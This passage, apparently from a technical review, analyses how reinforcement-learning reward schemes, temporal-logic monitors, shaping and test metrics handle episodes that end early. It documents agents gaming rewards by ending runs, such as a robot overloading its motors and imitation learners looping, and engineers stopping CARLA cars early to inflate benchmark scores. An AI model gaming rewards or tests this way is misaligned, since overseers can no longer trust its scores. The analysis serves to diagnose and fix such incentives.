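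Truncation can also make the code count the reward for a finished trace twice. Suppose the code gives a reward of 1 at the end of every episode whose trace satisfies *G ¬spill*, and also bootstraps when the time limit stops the run. V(s′, q′) already includes the reward that the robot would have received at a later end, so the code rewards the same verdict twice. The designer has to either withhold the reward at truncations or treat the time limit as a real end of the task.

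### Recording one kind of end as the other

A program that mixes up the two signals uses the wrong target. The table shows the effect for r = 0, γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 5.

| What happened | Recorded as | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot crashed | termination | 0 | correct |
| The robot crashed | truncation | 4.95 | credits the robot with a future it has lost |
| The clock ran out | truncation | 4.95 | correct |
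| The clock ran out | termination | 0 | teaches the robot that nothing follows |

The mistake in the last row was common for a long time. The same state gets a target of 4.95 when the robot passes through it early in an episode and 0 when the time limit ends the episode there, so its estimated value ends up somewhere in between. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) call the correction partial-episode bootstrapping in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, the usual reference for it.

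The simplest test was a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, and each episode lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a termination always headed for the nearer goal, while an agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to go for the goal worth 50, even from cells too far away to reach it within one episode. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, bootstrapping at the time limit let an agent trained on 200-step episodes hop for at least a million steps. In another task, a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and tests lasted 1,000, and the agent that bootstrapped at the time limit reached far more targets than the standard one.

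The mistake also interferes with experience replay, in which an agent relearns from stored steps. As the agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different places and more or less often, so old records become misleading. In a grid world where larger stores had slowed learning badly, Pardo and colleagues found that with bootstrapping at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) later repeated the main comparison in *Learning to Locomote*, using a different algorithm, TD3, and ten runs per setting. They too found large gains, especially for two simulated robots that often last until the time limit.

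Bootstrapping at the time limit is wrong if the limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues say that reaching the limit should then count as a termination, and that the agent should be able to observe how much time is left. Satisfying a formula that is evaluated on exactly H steps is a task of this kind. One of their examples has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. An agent that observes the time learns to stay in A until the last step and then jump.

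This is the final-step loophole in terms of rewards, since the agent jumps to B when no steps remain in which it would be penalized. If the code recorded the time limit as a truncation, it would add the discounted value of being stuck in B to the learning target. A penalty of 1 per step forever has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99, so the target for a late jump would be 1 − 99 = −98 and the agent would stay in A. Bootstrapping therefore closes the loophole when a time limit ends the run, but not when the agent opens an exit door, because opening the door really does end the episode.

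The opposite error is to record a crash as a truncation. The value of 5 is then an estimate that training never corrects, because no step starts from the crashed state. A neural network extrapolates this estimate from nearby states, such as the floor beside the ledge, so driving off the ledge looks about as good as stopping next to it.

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) tests this error in one arm of an experiment. Simulated agents had to balance a double pendulum, and an episode ended when it fell. With positive rewards, one algorithm averaged about 5,500 and 8,300 in two simulators when the code set the value after a fall to zero, but only 1,000 and 1,900 when it bootstrapped at every end. A second algorithm, a variant of soft actor-critic, performed well even when it bootstrapped at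 every end, so a designer can't rely on poor results to reveal the error.

### What current code does

Many algorithms don't stop at a one-step target. Generalized advantage estimation, a standard method, estimates how much better than expected each action turned out, using all the later steps of the episode. In Zehnder (2026), *rl-triton*, a paper on a software library for computing such estimates on graphics processors, the calculation takes this form:

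- δₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − termₜ)V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)
- Aₜ = δₜ + γλ(1 − endₜ)Aₜ₊₁

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the later steps count. The flag termₜ is 1 only at a termination, and it removes the value after a terminal state. The flag endₜ is 1 at a termination or a truncation, and it stops the sum from running into the next episode, which follows the current one in memory.

At a truncation, the code must get V(sₜ₊₁) from somewhere other than the stored entry at t + 1, which is the start of the next episode. Zehnder's library requires the caller to supply the value of the state where the time limit stopped the run. Using the stored entry is a worse mistake when there is a monitor, because the monitor also restarts with each episode. A paint robot stopped just after a spill would then receive the value of a clean robot at the start of the corridor.

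Not all software separates termination from truncation. PufferLib, a library for very fast simulation, has a single "done" flag for each step and no way to supply a value at a truncation, according to Zehnder, who tested version 3.0. If both formulas use the same flag, setting it at a time limit gives the state after the limit a value of zero, and leaving it unset lets rewards from the next episode leak into this one. Zehnder also warns that these errors often produce plausible numbers instead of a crash, so checks for invalid values miss them. The two-signal convention is well established in Gymnasium, but a designer still has to check whether the training code uses both signals.

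### Why zero can be attractive

A terminal state has a value of zero because no further reward follows it. If two actions bring the same immediate reward, but one ends the episode and the other leads to s′, the agent does better by ending the episode whenever V(s′) is negative.

Suppose the designer gives the paint robot a reward of −0.1 per step, to discourage delay, and 0.5 for reaching the dock. The robot never spills, and future rewards are not discounted. Crossing the corridor takes ten steps, for a total of −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. Driving into the stairwell gives 0, or −0.1 if the fall counts as a step. Falling at once is optimal either way, and a learner with perfect estimates would do it. If the fall counts as a step, crossing is better only when the dock reward exceeds 0.9. Under the same assumption, a robot that starts halfway along would finish the crossing even with the original rewards,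 because its five remaining steps give a total of 0.

If we now add 0.2 to every step's reward, each step earns 0.1. Falling earns 0.1 and crossing earns 1.5, but parking for a 50-step episode earns 5. Adding a constant can't change the best policy if all episodes are equally long, but when the agent can influence the length, a positive constant favors longer episodes and a negative one favors shorter episodes.

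Simulated walking robots show both effects. Their designers often add a survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step on which the robot hasn't fallen. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 and tested it without any bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best walking. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step.

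### Zeros in imitation learning

Sometimes a program learns the rewards, so no designer chooses their sign. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns a task from an expert's recorded runs. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods also gave terminal states zero reward, usually without stating it, and that the effect of this depended on the reward formula.

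One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by delaying the end of the episode. In one example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing collects the reward for the first move twice. With the example's reward values and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent learns to loop.

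Another formula, log D, is never positive and penalizes every step, which can lead agents to end episodes early in tasks that require survival. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so the rewards are mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

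The reward's sign alone can also produce good scores. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward. On Hopper, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, which a designer could easily have mistaken for successful imitation.

They fixed this by learning the value of the ending too. They added an absorbing state, which the agent enters after a terminal state and never leaves, and let the discriminator assign it a reward. If the expert's runs also end there, the discriminator treats the ending as expert-like and rewards it accordingly. With this correction, a simulated robot arm quickly learned to reach and push blocks from human demonstrations, while the version with −log(1 − D) and the implicit zero failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration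 in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the correction turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around each environment to supply the added states. It also depends on demonstrations that end in the right way, which a designer who starts from a formula may not have.

### Valuing the end below the alternative

Kobayashi proposes a rule that needs no demonstrations. Instead of zero, the code starts from the ordinary bootstrapped value and subtracts a correction U that is never negative:

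target = r + γV(s′) − U

U grows with the gap between V(s) and V(s′) and with the gap between V(s) and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the last reward forever. When both gaps are small, the agent has probably reached a steady state and U is close to zero. At Kobayashi's default setting and γ = 0.99, U is roughly 0.12 times the combined gaps.

Suppose a failing robot receives r = −0.1 and expects −5 from continuing, so that V(s) = V(s′) = −5. Under the zero convention, the target for a crash is −0.1, so crashing looks much better than continuing. Kobayashi's rule gives −0.1 − 4.95 − 0.62 = −5.67, which makes crashing look worse. If V(s) and V(s′) are +5 instead, the rule gives −0.1 + 4.95 − 1.85 = 3.00, which is below the value of continuing but above the zero convention's −0.1. The rule therefore discourages crashes best when the expected future is bad, and is more lenient about them than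 the zero convention when it is good.

In another version of the pendulum experiments, Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive. When the value after a fall was set to zero, both algorithms scored between 35 and 141, compared with 5,500 or more with positive rewards. With the new rule, they scored between about 6,000 and 9,100. Each figure is an average over 12 training runs.

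Adding a constant to the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the constant still applies after the episode ends. Kobayashi omits this condition and describes the low scores as a failure to learn the optimal policy. But with a terminal value of zero and a penalty at every step, dropping the pendulum quickly maximizes the sum of rewards. The algorithms had learned to do this, and the low scores came from combining those rewards with that terminal value.

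### Correct flags and the same exploit

A further experiment by Kobayashi separates this problem from the coding errors. A real robot, a chain of five motorized joints hanging from a bar, had to swing as widely as possible with its joints in step. The reward was always negative. An episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere, and otherwise ended after 300 steps, or about 15 seconds. The code did not treat the time limit as a termination, so the learning targets were correct for both kinds of ending. The agent that used a value of zero after a failure still learned to overload its motors as fast as possible.

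An agent that also bootstrapped after failures kept repeating them, because the reward did not depend on electric current. Only the agent with the underestimated value learned to swing. The experiment was small, with three training runs per method on one robot, but the first agent behaved as expected from the arithmetic. Kobayashi's rule is also a heuristic, and it did no better than plain bootstrapping in a simulated balancing task with rare rewards.

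In both the overloaded motor and the unlabelled stairwell examples, the ending was undesirable but nothing in the objective counted against it. The stairwell problem arises even without negative rewards. With a reward of 1 for satisfying *G ¬spill*, the correct target for falling is 1, because the fall is a true termination, while crossing is worth only 0.60. Discounting also favours falling, since even a robot that never spills gets its reward at the tenth step, where it is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. Falling is therefore the best policy even though the termination flags and value estimates are correct.

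Correct flags remove the incentives created by recording the end of an episode wrongly, such as treating a time limit as death or a crash as an interruption. They don't remove incentives that come from the rewards, the labels or the formula. Recording the fall in the stairwell as a truncation wouldn't fix that problem either, because the algorithm would then credit the robot with an estimate of its future reward from the bottom of the stairs. That estimate could well be high, since the monitor would still be in its "clean" state.

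## What do reward schemes and test scores give an unfinished run?

A learning algorithm spreads the reward at the end of an episode back over the steps that led there. If the episode can end while the formula is still undecided, the designer needs a reward for that case, and published systems handle this in different ways.

### Plus one, minus one, zero

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained agents to follow LTL instructions that did not appear in training. After each step, a program rewrites the instruction to keep only what remains to be done, so "go to red and then to green" becomes "go to green" once the agent has reached red. The agent receives +1 when the instruction becomes true, −1 when it becomes false, and 0 otherwise, much like the three-valued verdicts of runtime verification. The episode ends at the first +1 or −1, or when the environment reaches one of its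 own terminal states. Those states carry no reward of their own, so a run that ends in one with its instruction still pending receives 0.

Suppose the paint robot has the instruction *G ¬spill ∧ F goal*, and P is the probability of a clean crossing. Crossing has an expected reward of P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1, and falling down the stairwell has a reward of 0, so falling is better when P is below one half. With ten steps and a spill risk p per step, P is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to one half when p is about 6.7 per cent.

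| Spill risk per step | P | Crossing | Falling, pending pays 0 | Falling, pending pays −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | −1 |
| 6.7% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 | −1 |
| 8% | 0.43 | −0.13 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | 0.11 | −0.79 | 0 | −1 |

Under LTLf, a spill and a fall both make the formula false, but this scheme penalizes only the spill. If the designer also gives a reward of −1 when the formula is still pending at the end, falling earns −1, and trying to cross is better whenever there is any chance of a clean crossing.

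More generally, if a satisfied formula gives a reward of a, a pending one b and a falsified one c, crossing has an expected reward of aP + c(1 − P), and falling is better when P < (b − c)/(a − c). A designer who wants a more careful robot might lower the reward for a spill from −1 to −10. The threshold then rises from 1/2 to 10/11, and falling becomes the best choice at any spill risk above about 1 per cent per step. If a falsified formula gives 0, the same as a pending one, the threshold is zero and falling is never better than crossing.

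Discounting makes the penalty for pending formulas count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.99, a robot that parks until a time limit at step 50 and then gets −1 has a discounted return of about −0.61. At a spill risk of 20 per cent, crossing is worth about −0.77, so parking scores higher if a parked robot can't spill. If the code applies the penalty only at terminal states and not at the time limit, parking is worth 0, just as falling was.

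For *G ¬spill* alone, the scheme never gives +1, because the rewritten instruction stays "never spill" as long as the robot obeys it. Falling and safe parking are both worth 0, and crossing at a 5 per cent risk is worth −0.40. For formulas that no finite run can decide, Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest giving a reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million.

The definition in *LTL2Action* also affects which labels count. The program rewrites the instruction using the label of the state the agent leaves and the action it takes. If the labels depend only on where the agent is standing, the program never uses the label of a terminal state, because the agent takes no action there. Driving into a bomb cell that ends the episode would then give a reward of 0 instead of −1. Bacchiani warns about this error, and an implementation can avoid it by letting the label depend on where the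 action leads.

*Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (Tuli, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds the same +1, −1 and 0 to the points of a cooking game. Violating an instruction also ends the episode, even if the game would have continued. In practice, the agent can violate only the instruction to examine the cookbook at the next step. The recipe is a list of "eventually" requirements, which the rewriting can never turn into "false". If the game ends with the meal half prepared, the agent keeps the points it has earned and gets no penalty for the unfinished steps.

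### Payments during the run

Other systems give a reward at every step, so an agent that ends the run early misses the later rewards. Under the basic scheme of De Giacomo and colleagues, with a reward of r per step, the falling robot receives r once for *G ¬spill*. The crossing robot receives r after every step until it spills, for an expected total of 7.6r. Crossing therefore scores higher than falling, but a robot that parks safely for 50 steps receives 50r.

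The optional proposition *Done*, which marks the end of an episode, removes this advantage because it is also true at the bottom of the stairwell. If a designer gives reward only at the end, based on *G ¬spill ∧ F Done*, the agent receives r for a fall and an average of 0.60r for a crossing.

These rewards are added to the agent's own rewards, which may be enough to keep it working. If the robot gets a reward of D for reaching the dock, spill or no spill, crossing is worth D + 0.60r and falling is worth r, so crossing is better when D exceeds 0.40r. De Giacomo and colleagues' paper does not cover how to scale the two kinds of reward relative to each other.

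*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses monitors that base the reward on the degree to which a formula holds. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1, "always" takes the lowest value so far, and "eventually" takes the highest. If *goal* measures the fraction of the corridor covered, a robot that drives halfway and turns back still gets half credit for *F goal* at every later step.

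Their monitors treat safety formulas more strictly. From the step where the agent violates one, it receives a fixed reward ζ, which is zero or negative, at every step and no other rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli intend this to cover both failures that end the episode and hazards that don't. But the total penalty depends on how long the run lasts. With ζ = −1, a robot that spills at its third step and drives on to the dock receives −1 at each of steps 3 to 10, a total of −8. If it falls down a stairwell at the fourth step instead of driving on, its total is only −2. The penalty therefore gives a robot that has already spilled a reason to end its run.

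Many of their specifications also subtract 1 per step to encourage speed. In Cliff Walking, a grid world where stepping off a cliff ends the episode, this does not give agents a reason to fall. With γ = 0.9, the discounted step penalties total at most 10 even if an agent wanders forever, while the penalty for falling is 25.

The published specification for Frozen Lake gives *G ¬reach_hole* a weight of −10, which would reverse the intended incentive. As written, the agent loses 10 at every step it stays out of the holes, and another 1 for time. With ζ = 0, falling into a hole would stop these losses, so the agent would do best to head for a hole if one were nearer than the goal. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because Adalat and Belardinelli describe the rule as a penalty for falling in, and their Boolean monitor led to slightly more task completion than the environment's own reward,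 62 per cent against 59.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) interprets formulas over infinite traces. Its automaton accepts a run if the run visits certain accepting states infinitely often. Its objective gives a reward of 1 for each visit, discounted over time, and 0 otherwise, dropping the −1 for falsified formulas. A robot that falls and a robot that spills both receive 0 for *G ¬spill ∧ F goal*, so crossing is better than falling unless a spill is certain.

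For *G ¬spill*, the robot starts in an accepting state, and the result depends on what happens after the fall. With γ = 0.99, if visits to accepting states stop when the episode ends, crossing is worth about 8.2 and falling 2.0. If the final state instead repeats forever and nobody can spill the paint after the delivery, crossing is worth about 62 and falling 100. The formal model has no terminal states, so it does not determine which calculation applies.

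### Verdicts at the end

*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* counts an unbroken "always" as satisfied when the episode ends. If the code applies this rule to every ending, a fall earns the full reward immediately. The paper's grid example also subtracts 0.1 per move, so in that case even a robot that never spills would do better by falling immediately than by crossing.

Ansarifard and colleagues append an end marker to each complete trace and count a trace without one as unsatisfied. Their results suggest that runs stopped by the time limit usually received the marker, because the Trajectory Transformer satisfied *G ¬bomb* far more often than it reached a goal. However, 53.0 per cent of its runs avoided the bombs and only 49.9 per cent satisfied the formula, so about 3 per cent were safe but counted as unsatisfied, which missing markers would explain.

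Their training method also lets the model end a trace early, even without an exit in the environment. The model predicts an end marker along with the states and actions, and training favours sampled traces that satisfy the formula. A trace that ends after one safe step satisfies *G ¬bomb*, so the model can improve on this training term by predicting early ends. The other training term, which favours matching the recorded runs, works against this. The published metrics don't include the lengths of the predicted traces, so readers can't tell from them whether the model learned to end early.

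Brindise and colleagues give an algorithm that decides open formulas at the last step, but they only sketch how rewards might use the result. One sketch rewards any progress record that earlier behaviour did not produce. If *F goal* was still open at step 1 in the earlier runs, a fall that ended the episode at step 1 would make it false there and earn the reward for new behaviour.

The table applies the schemes to the paint robot at a 5 per cent spill risk, with every reward unit set to 1, ζ = 0, and an episode that ends at the dock. Each pair gives the value of crossing first and the value of falling second. Only the row for Jackermeier and Abate uses discounting, and the table excludes the environment's own rewards.

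| System | Rule for an early terminal state | G ¬spill | G ¬spill ∧ F goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaezipoor and colleagues; Tuli and colleagues | a pending formula pays 0 | −0.40, 0 | 0.20, 0 |
| *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* | none given | 0.20, 1 if the end rule covers it; −0.40, 0 if not | not specified |
| De Giacomo and colleagues, basic | the last step pays like any other | 7.6, 1 | 0.60, 0 |
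| De Giacomo and colleagues, with *Done* | one payment at the end | 0.60, 1 | 0.60, 0 |
| Adalat and Belardinelli, true-or-false monitor | the last step pays like any other | 7.6, 1 | 0.60, 0 |
| Jackermeier and Abate | no terminal states in the model | 8.2, 2.0 if visits stop; 62, 100 if the last state repeats | 0.54, 0 or 54, 0 |
| Ansarifard and colleagues, satisfaction rate | the finite reading, given an end marker | 0.60, 1 | 0.60, 0 |

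On *G ¬spill*, falling scores higher than crossing in every scheme that doesn't give a reward for each step. On the combined formula, crossing scores higher in every row with a specified value, but under +1, −1 and 0 its advantage would disappear if the spill risk were slightly higher.

### Credit for progress on an abandoned task

Learning is slow when rewards come only at the end, so designers often add shaping rewards for progress. The standard method, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Adalat and Belardinelli note that this form leaves the best policy unchanged. In episodes that end, this holds only if the potential at the end is handled correctly.

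When we add up the discounted shaping rewards over n steps, every intermediate potential cancels, because each step adds the potential that the next step subtracts. What remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can change Φ(sₙ) by choosing where to end the run, but it can't change Φ(s₀). If every terminal state has zero potential, the Φ(sₙ) term vanishes and all policies that end the run gain or lose the same amount. Otherwise, the agent keeps credit for the progress it had made when it stopped.

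Suppose the paint robot's potential is the number of cells it has crossed, from 0 to 10, and drops to 0 after a spill. A clean delivery earns 10, and nothing else earns or costs anything. The robot has reached the halfway point without a spill, but the rest of the floor is uneven, and its chance of finishing cleanly is only 0.2. There is an unlabelled stairwell beside it. Ignoring discounting, the totals for the episode are:

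| | Continue | Fall at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2 | 0 |
| Shaping, potential kept at the end | 4 | 5 |
| Shaping, potential set to zero at the end | 2 | 0 |

If the terminal potential is kept, a clean delivery is worth 10 + 10 = 20, so a 0.2 chance of one is worth 4. The fall is worth more, at 5, because the agent keeps the credit for the 5 cells already crossed. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes that credit on the last step and restores the original comparison.

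Potentials based on a monitor make this mistake easy. A designer might assign a potential of 1 to fetching a key and 2 to also opening a door. If the agent dies holding the key, the monitor stays in its "key fetched" state, so code that looks up the potential from the monitor's state alone returns 1.

With negative potentials, the correct rule can seem to reward falling. If the potential is minus the number of cells left to the dock, a robot that falls at the start gets +10 in one step, because the potential jumps from −10 to 0. A robot that crosses the corridor also gets +10 in total, so the +10 doesn't change how the two runs compare.

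When a time limit cuts off a run that could have continued, the final state should keep its potential. With shaping, the learned value of a state is its original value minus its potential, V(s′) − Φ(s′). At a truncation, the code adds γ times this value to a shaping reward that contains γΦ(s′), so the two potentials cancel. Setting the potential to zero would leave −γΦ(s′) in the target and penalize the agent for the progress it had made when time ran out.

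### Totals, rates and exposure

Test scores have similar problems, even when the training rewards are sound. The simplest safety score is the number of violations per episode, which decreases when episodes get shorter. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for length but distorts the score in another way. The table compares four robots, assuming that a robot can spill more than once, keeps driving after a spill, and has a 0.05 chance of spilling at each step of driving but no chance while falling or waiting in a sheltered corner.

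| Robot | Steps | Spills per episode | Spills per step | Episodes without a spill | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses | 10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Drives two steps, then falls | 3 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Falls at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Waits 40 steps, then crosses | 50 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.60 | 1 |

The first two robots drive equally badly, but the second has one fifth as many spills per episode because it leaves early. Counting spills per step narrows this gap, but it makes the robot that waits look five times safer than the one that sets off immediately, though both spill equally often on the way to the dock. The number of spills per delivery is 0.5 for both of those robots, but it is undefined for robots that deliver nothing.

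Counting "no violation observed" as success also hides how much each robot was tested. If every step carries the same independent risk of a spill, the 95 per cent upper limit on that risk after N steps without a spill is roughly 3/N. The limit is about 0.3 per cent after a hundred clean crossings, which contain 1,000 steps, but about 3 per cent after a hundred episodes that end after one step. Both robots have a perfect score on *G ¬spill*, but the second score is much weaker evidence that the robot can drive without spilling.

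Some test formulas avoid the problem. The specifications in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), a later system for following new LTL instructions, include

¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f))))

The agent must reach b, then d, then f, and avoid a different region on each leg. Every prohibition is the left side of an until operator, so under the finite reading a run that ends before reaching f fails.

Scores that give partial credit can hide unfinished runs as well. Tuli and colleagues tested GATA, an earlier agent for text games, on recipes with one added preparation step. Its success rate on the whole task was only about half its normalized game points, and the paper that introduced GATA had reported only the points. In every setting Tuli and colleagues tested, the agent looked at the cookbook in at most 15 per cent of games, so it usually played without knowing the recipe.

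Adalat and Belardinelli use a separate task-completion score, which the agent never receives in training. It rates the last step of the episode from 0 to 1, whether the run ended in success, failure or a time limit. In the grid worlds with water or cliffs, a run that ends in the hazard scores 0, so dying early can't raise the score. In Cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole and move to a goal position, the score is the average of how close the cart is to the goal and how upright the pole is. A cart that drops its pole at the goal, which ends the episode, scores 0.5, about the same as a cart that keeps the pole upright for the whole episode but never leaves the start.

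Ordinary return can be just as uninformative. In Ansarifard and colleagues' experiments, adding the formula *G ¬bomb* to training raised the Trajectory Transformer's average return from −0.929 to −0.792, although it still almost never reached a goal, so most of the gain probably came from runs that avoided the bombs without reaching a goal. The Decision Transformer that reached a goal on every run had a return of −0.780. If the two experiments used the same rewards, an agent that always reaches a goal and one that almost never does differ by only 0.012 in return.

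## Has early ending been exploited in practice?

Engineers have deliberately ended runs early to raise a score, and agents have learned to end their own runs under ordinary rewards. No documented case fully matches the robot in the stairwell. A full match would be an agent that learned to end its own run because doing so raised its score, where the score came from a formula evaluated over finite traces. Kobayashi's jointed robot, which learned to overload its motors, falls short only because its score did not come from such a formula. The best-documented case is a public benchmark for self-driving software, where the score resembles a temporal formula but the engineers, not the agent, chose when to stop.

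### A driving benchmark that rewarded stopping

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, to which research teams submit programs that drive set routes through simulated towns. In version 2.0 of the leaderboard, the driving score for a route was the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor. This factor started at 1 and was multiplied by a number below 1 for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

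This score is close to *G ¬infraction ∧ F finish* with partial credit for both parts. A car commits most infractions while moving, so a car that stops keeps its current penalty factor and loses only the credit for the rest of the route.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping pays. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and x the fraction that the car completes. Let I be the infraction coefficient, the factor by which the penalty shrinks over a typical kilometre. The expected score is then roughly

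DS(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

The maximum occurs where the derivative of the function's logarithm, 1/x + L ln I, is zero, which gives x = −1/(L ln I). If this x is below 1, the car does best to stop before the end. For the test routes, which average 10.295 km, that happens whenever I is below 0.907.

The best stopping distance, xL, is −1/ln I, whatever the length of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 for their program, so it should stop after 1.18 km, or 11.5 per cent of the route. Because I and L were only estimates, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. Their entry came first in one track of the 2024 CARLA challenge and second in the other.

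They also measured the effect on 20 long validation routes, first in a shorter report on the challenge and then in the full paper. In these tests the car stopped after about 1 km.

| Test | Stops early | Route completed (%) | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge report | no | 70.1 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Challenge report | yes | 8.0 | 0.59 | 4.81 |
| Full paper, trained on all towns | no | 68.53 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
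| Full paper, trained on all towns | yes | 11.47 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Full paper, test town withheld | no | 50.20 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Full paper, test town withheld | yes | 10.91 | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping multiplied the score by 3.5 to 7, although the driving was no better. (The scores are not the products of the other two columns because the leaderboard multiplies them for each route and then averages.) The formula correctly predicted that stopping helps, but it exaggerates the gain. With I = 0.43, it predicts a score of about 0.02 for finishing a test route, whereas the program scored 0.70 to 1.08 on the validation routes without stopping.

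The incentive to stop early is strongest for bad drivers. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that uses information from inside the simulator, scored 40.20 without stopping early. Its results imply a coefficient of roughly 0.93, slightly above the threshold for routes of that length, so stopping early would not have helped it.

The CARLA organisers wrote that participants had worked out over time that the best approach was to end the simulation after a certain percentage of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues argue that every good entry on the leaderboard must have used early termination "either explicitly or implicitly", because none completed more than 18.1 per cent of the route. This is weaker evidence of deliberate stopping, because a program can also fail to finish by getting stuck. In their own results, UniAD, another driving program, completed only 1.42 per cent of the validation routes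 with no early stop.

In all of these tests, the team had added the stop as a line of code. The driving program was an imitation learner, trained to copy recorded driving, and never received the driving score as a reward. The case therefore shows that the score rewards ending early and that people who understood the score exploited this. It doesn't show that an agent would discover the strategy by itself, although a learner trained directly on this score would have a strong incentive to.

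### How CARLA changed the score

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the accumulated penalty factor with the infraction coefficient I, which measures infractions per kilometre driven. The score becomes roughly 100·x·I. At a constant infraction rate, it rises linearly with the distance covered, so finishing the route gives the highest score.

CARLA changed the score for version 2.1 of the leaderboard, from March 2025, but chose a different formula. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is now

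P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. A first infraction costs almost the same as before. One red light gives 1/1.4, or 0.71, against 0.7 under the old rule. The two rules differ when infractions pile up: after ten red lights the factor is 0.2 instead of 0.03.

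In a constructed case that shows the effect, a car on a 10 km route runs red lights at random, once per kilometre on average, and commits no other infractions. The table gives its expected score out of 100 if it stops at various points. The proposed score uses the original penalty factors.

| Car stops after | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Zimmerlin and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
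| 3.3 km | 12.3 | 15.8 | 23.8 |
| 5 km | 11.2 | 18.4 | 35.4 |
| 10 km (finishes) | 5.0 | 21.4 | 70.4 |

Under version 2.0, the car scores highest by stopping after 3.3 km. (The approximation above, which uses the average number of infractions instead of a random number, gives 2.8 km.) Under both newer versions, the car scores highest by finishing the route, though driving the second half adds only three points under version 2.1.

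Under CARLA's new score, a car can still gain by stopping early if it can tell that the road ahead is harder than the road behind. The organisers wrote that early stopping would "no longer be valid", which is true for a car whose infraction rate is constant. Suppose a car has covered 80 per cent of its route without an infraction and expects to run a red light at the last junction. If it stops, it scores 80. If it finishes the route but runs the light, it scores 100/1.4, or about 71.

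The proposal by Zimmerlin and colleagues also removes this incentive, because one red light on a 10 km route would leave the score at 96. For the same reason, it is lenient about serious infractions, and hitting a pedestrian would lower the score by only 7 per cent. They suggest that harsher penalties could compensate, and in their own tests they multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2, so that hitting a pedestrian lowers the score by 21 per cent.

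Researchers now use all three scores. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports the proposed score on the long validation routes because the official score gives inconsistent results there. It reports the official score on two other benchmarks. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the version 2.1 formula as a strong incentive to complete the route. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses the multiplicative penalty.

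The old score does not always reward stopping early. On a benchmark of short routes such as Bench2Drive, where each route is about 150 metres long, stopping early would raise the score only if the value of *I* were below about 0.001. Whether a published driving score could reward stopping therefore depends on the length of the routes as well as the formula.

### Dying on purpose under ordinary rewards

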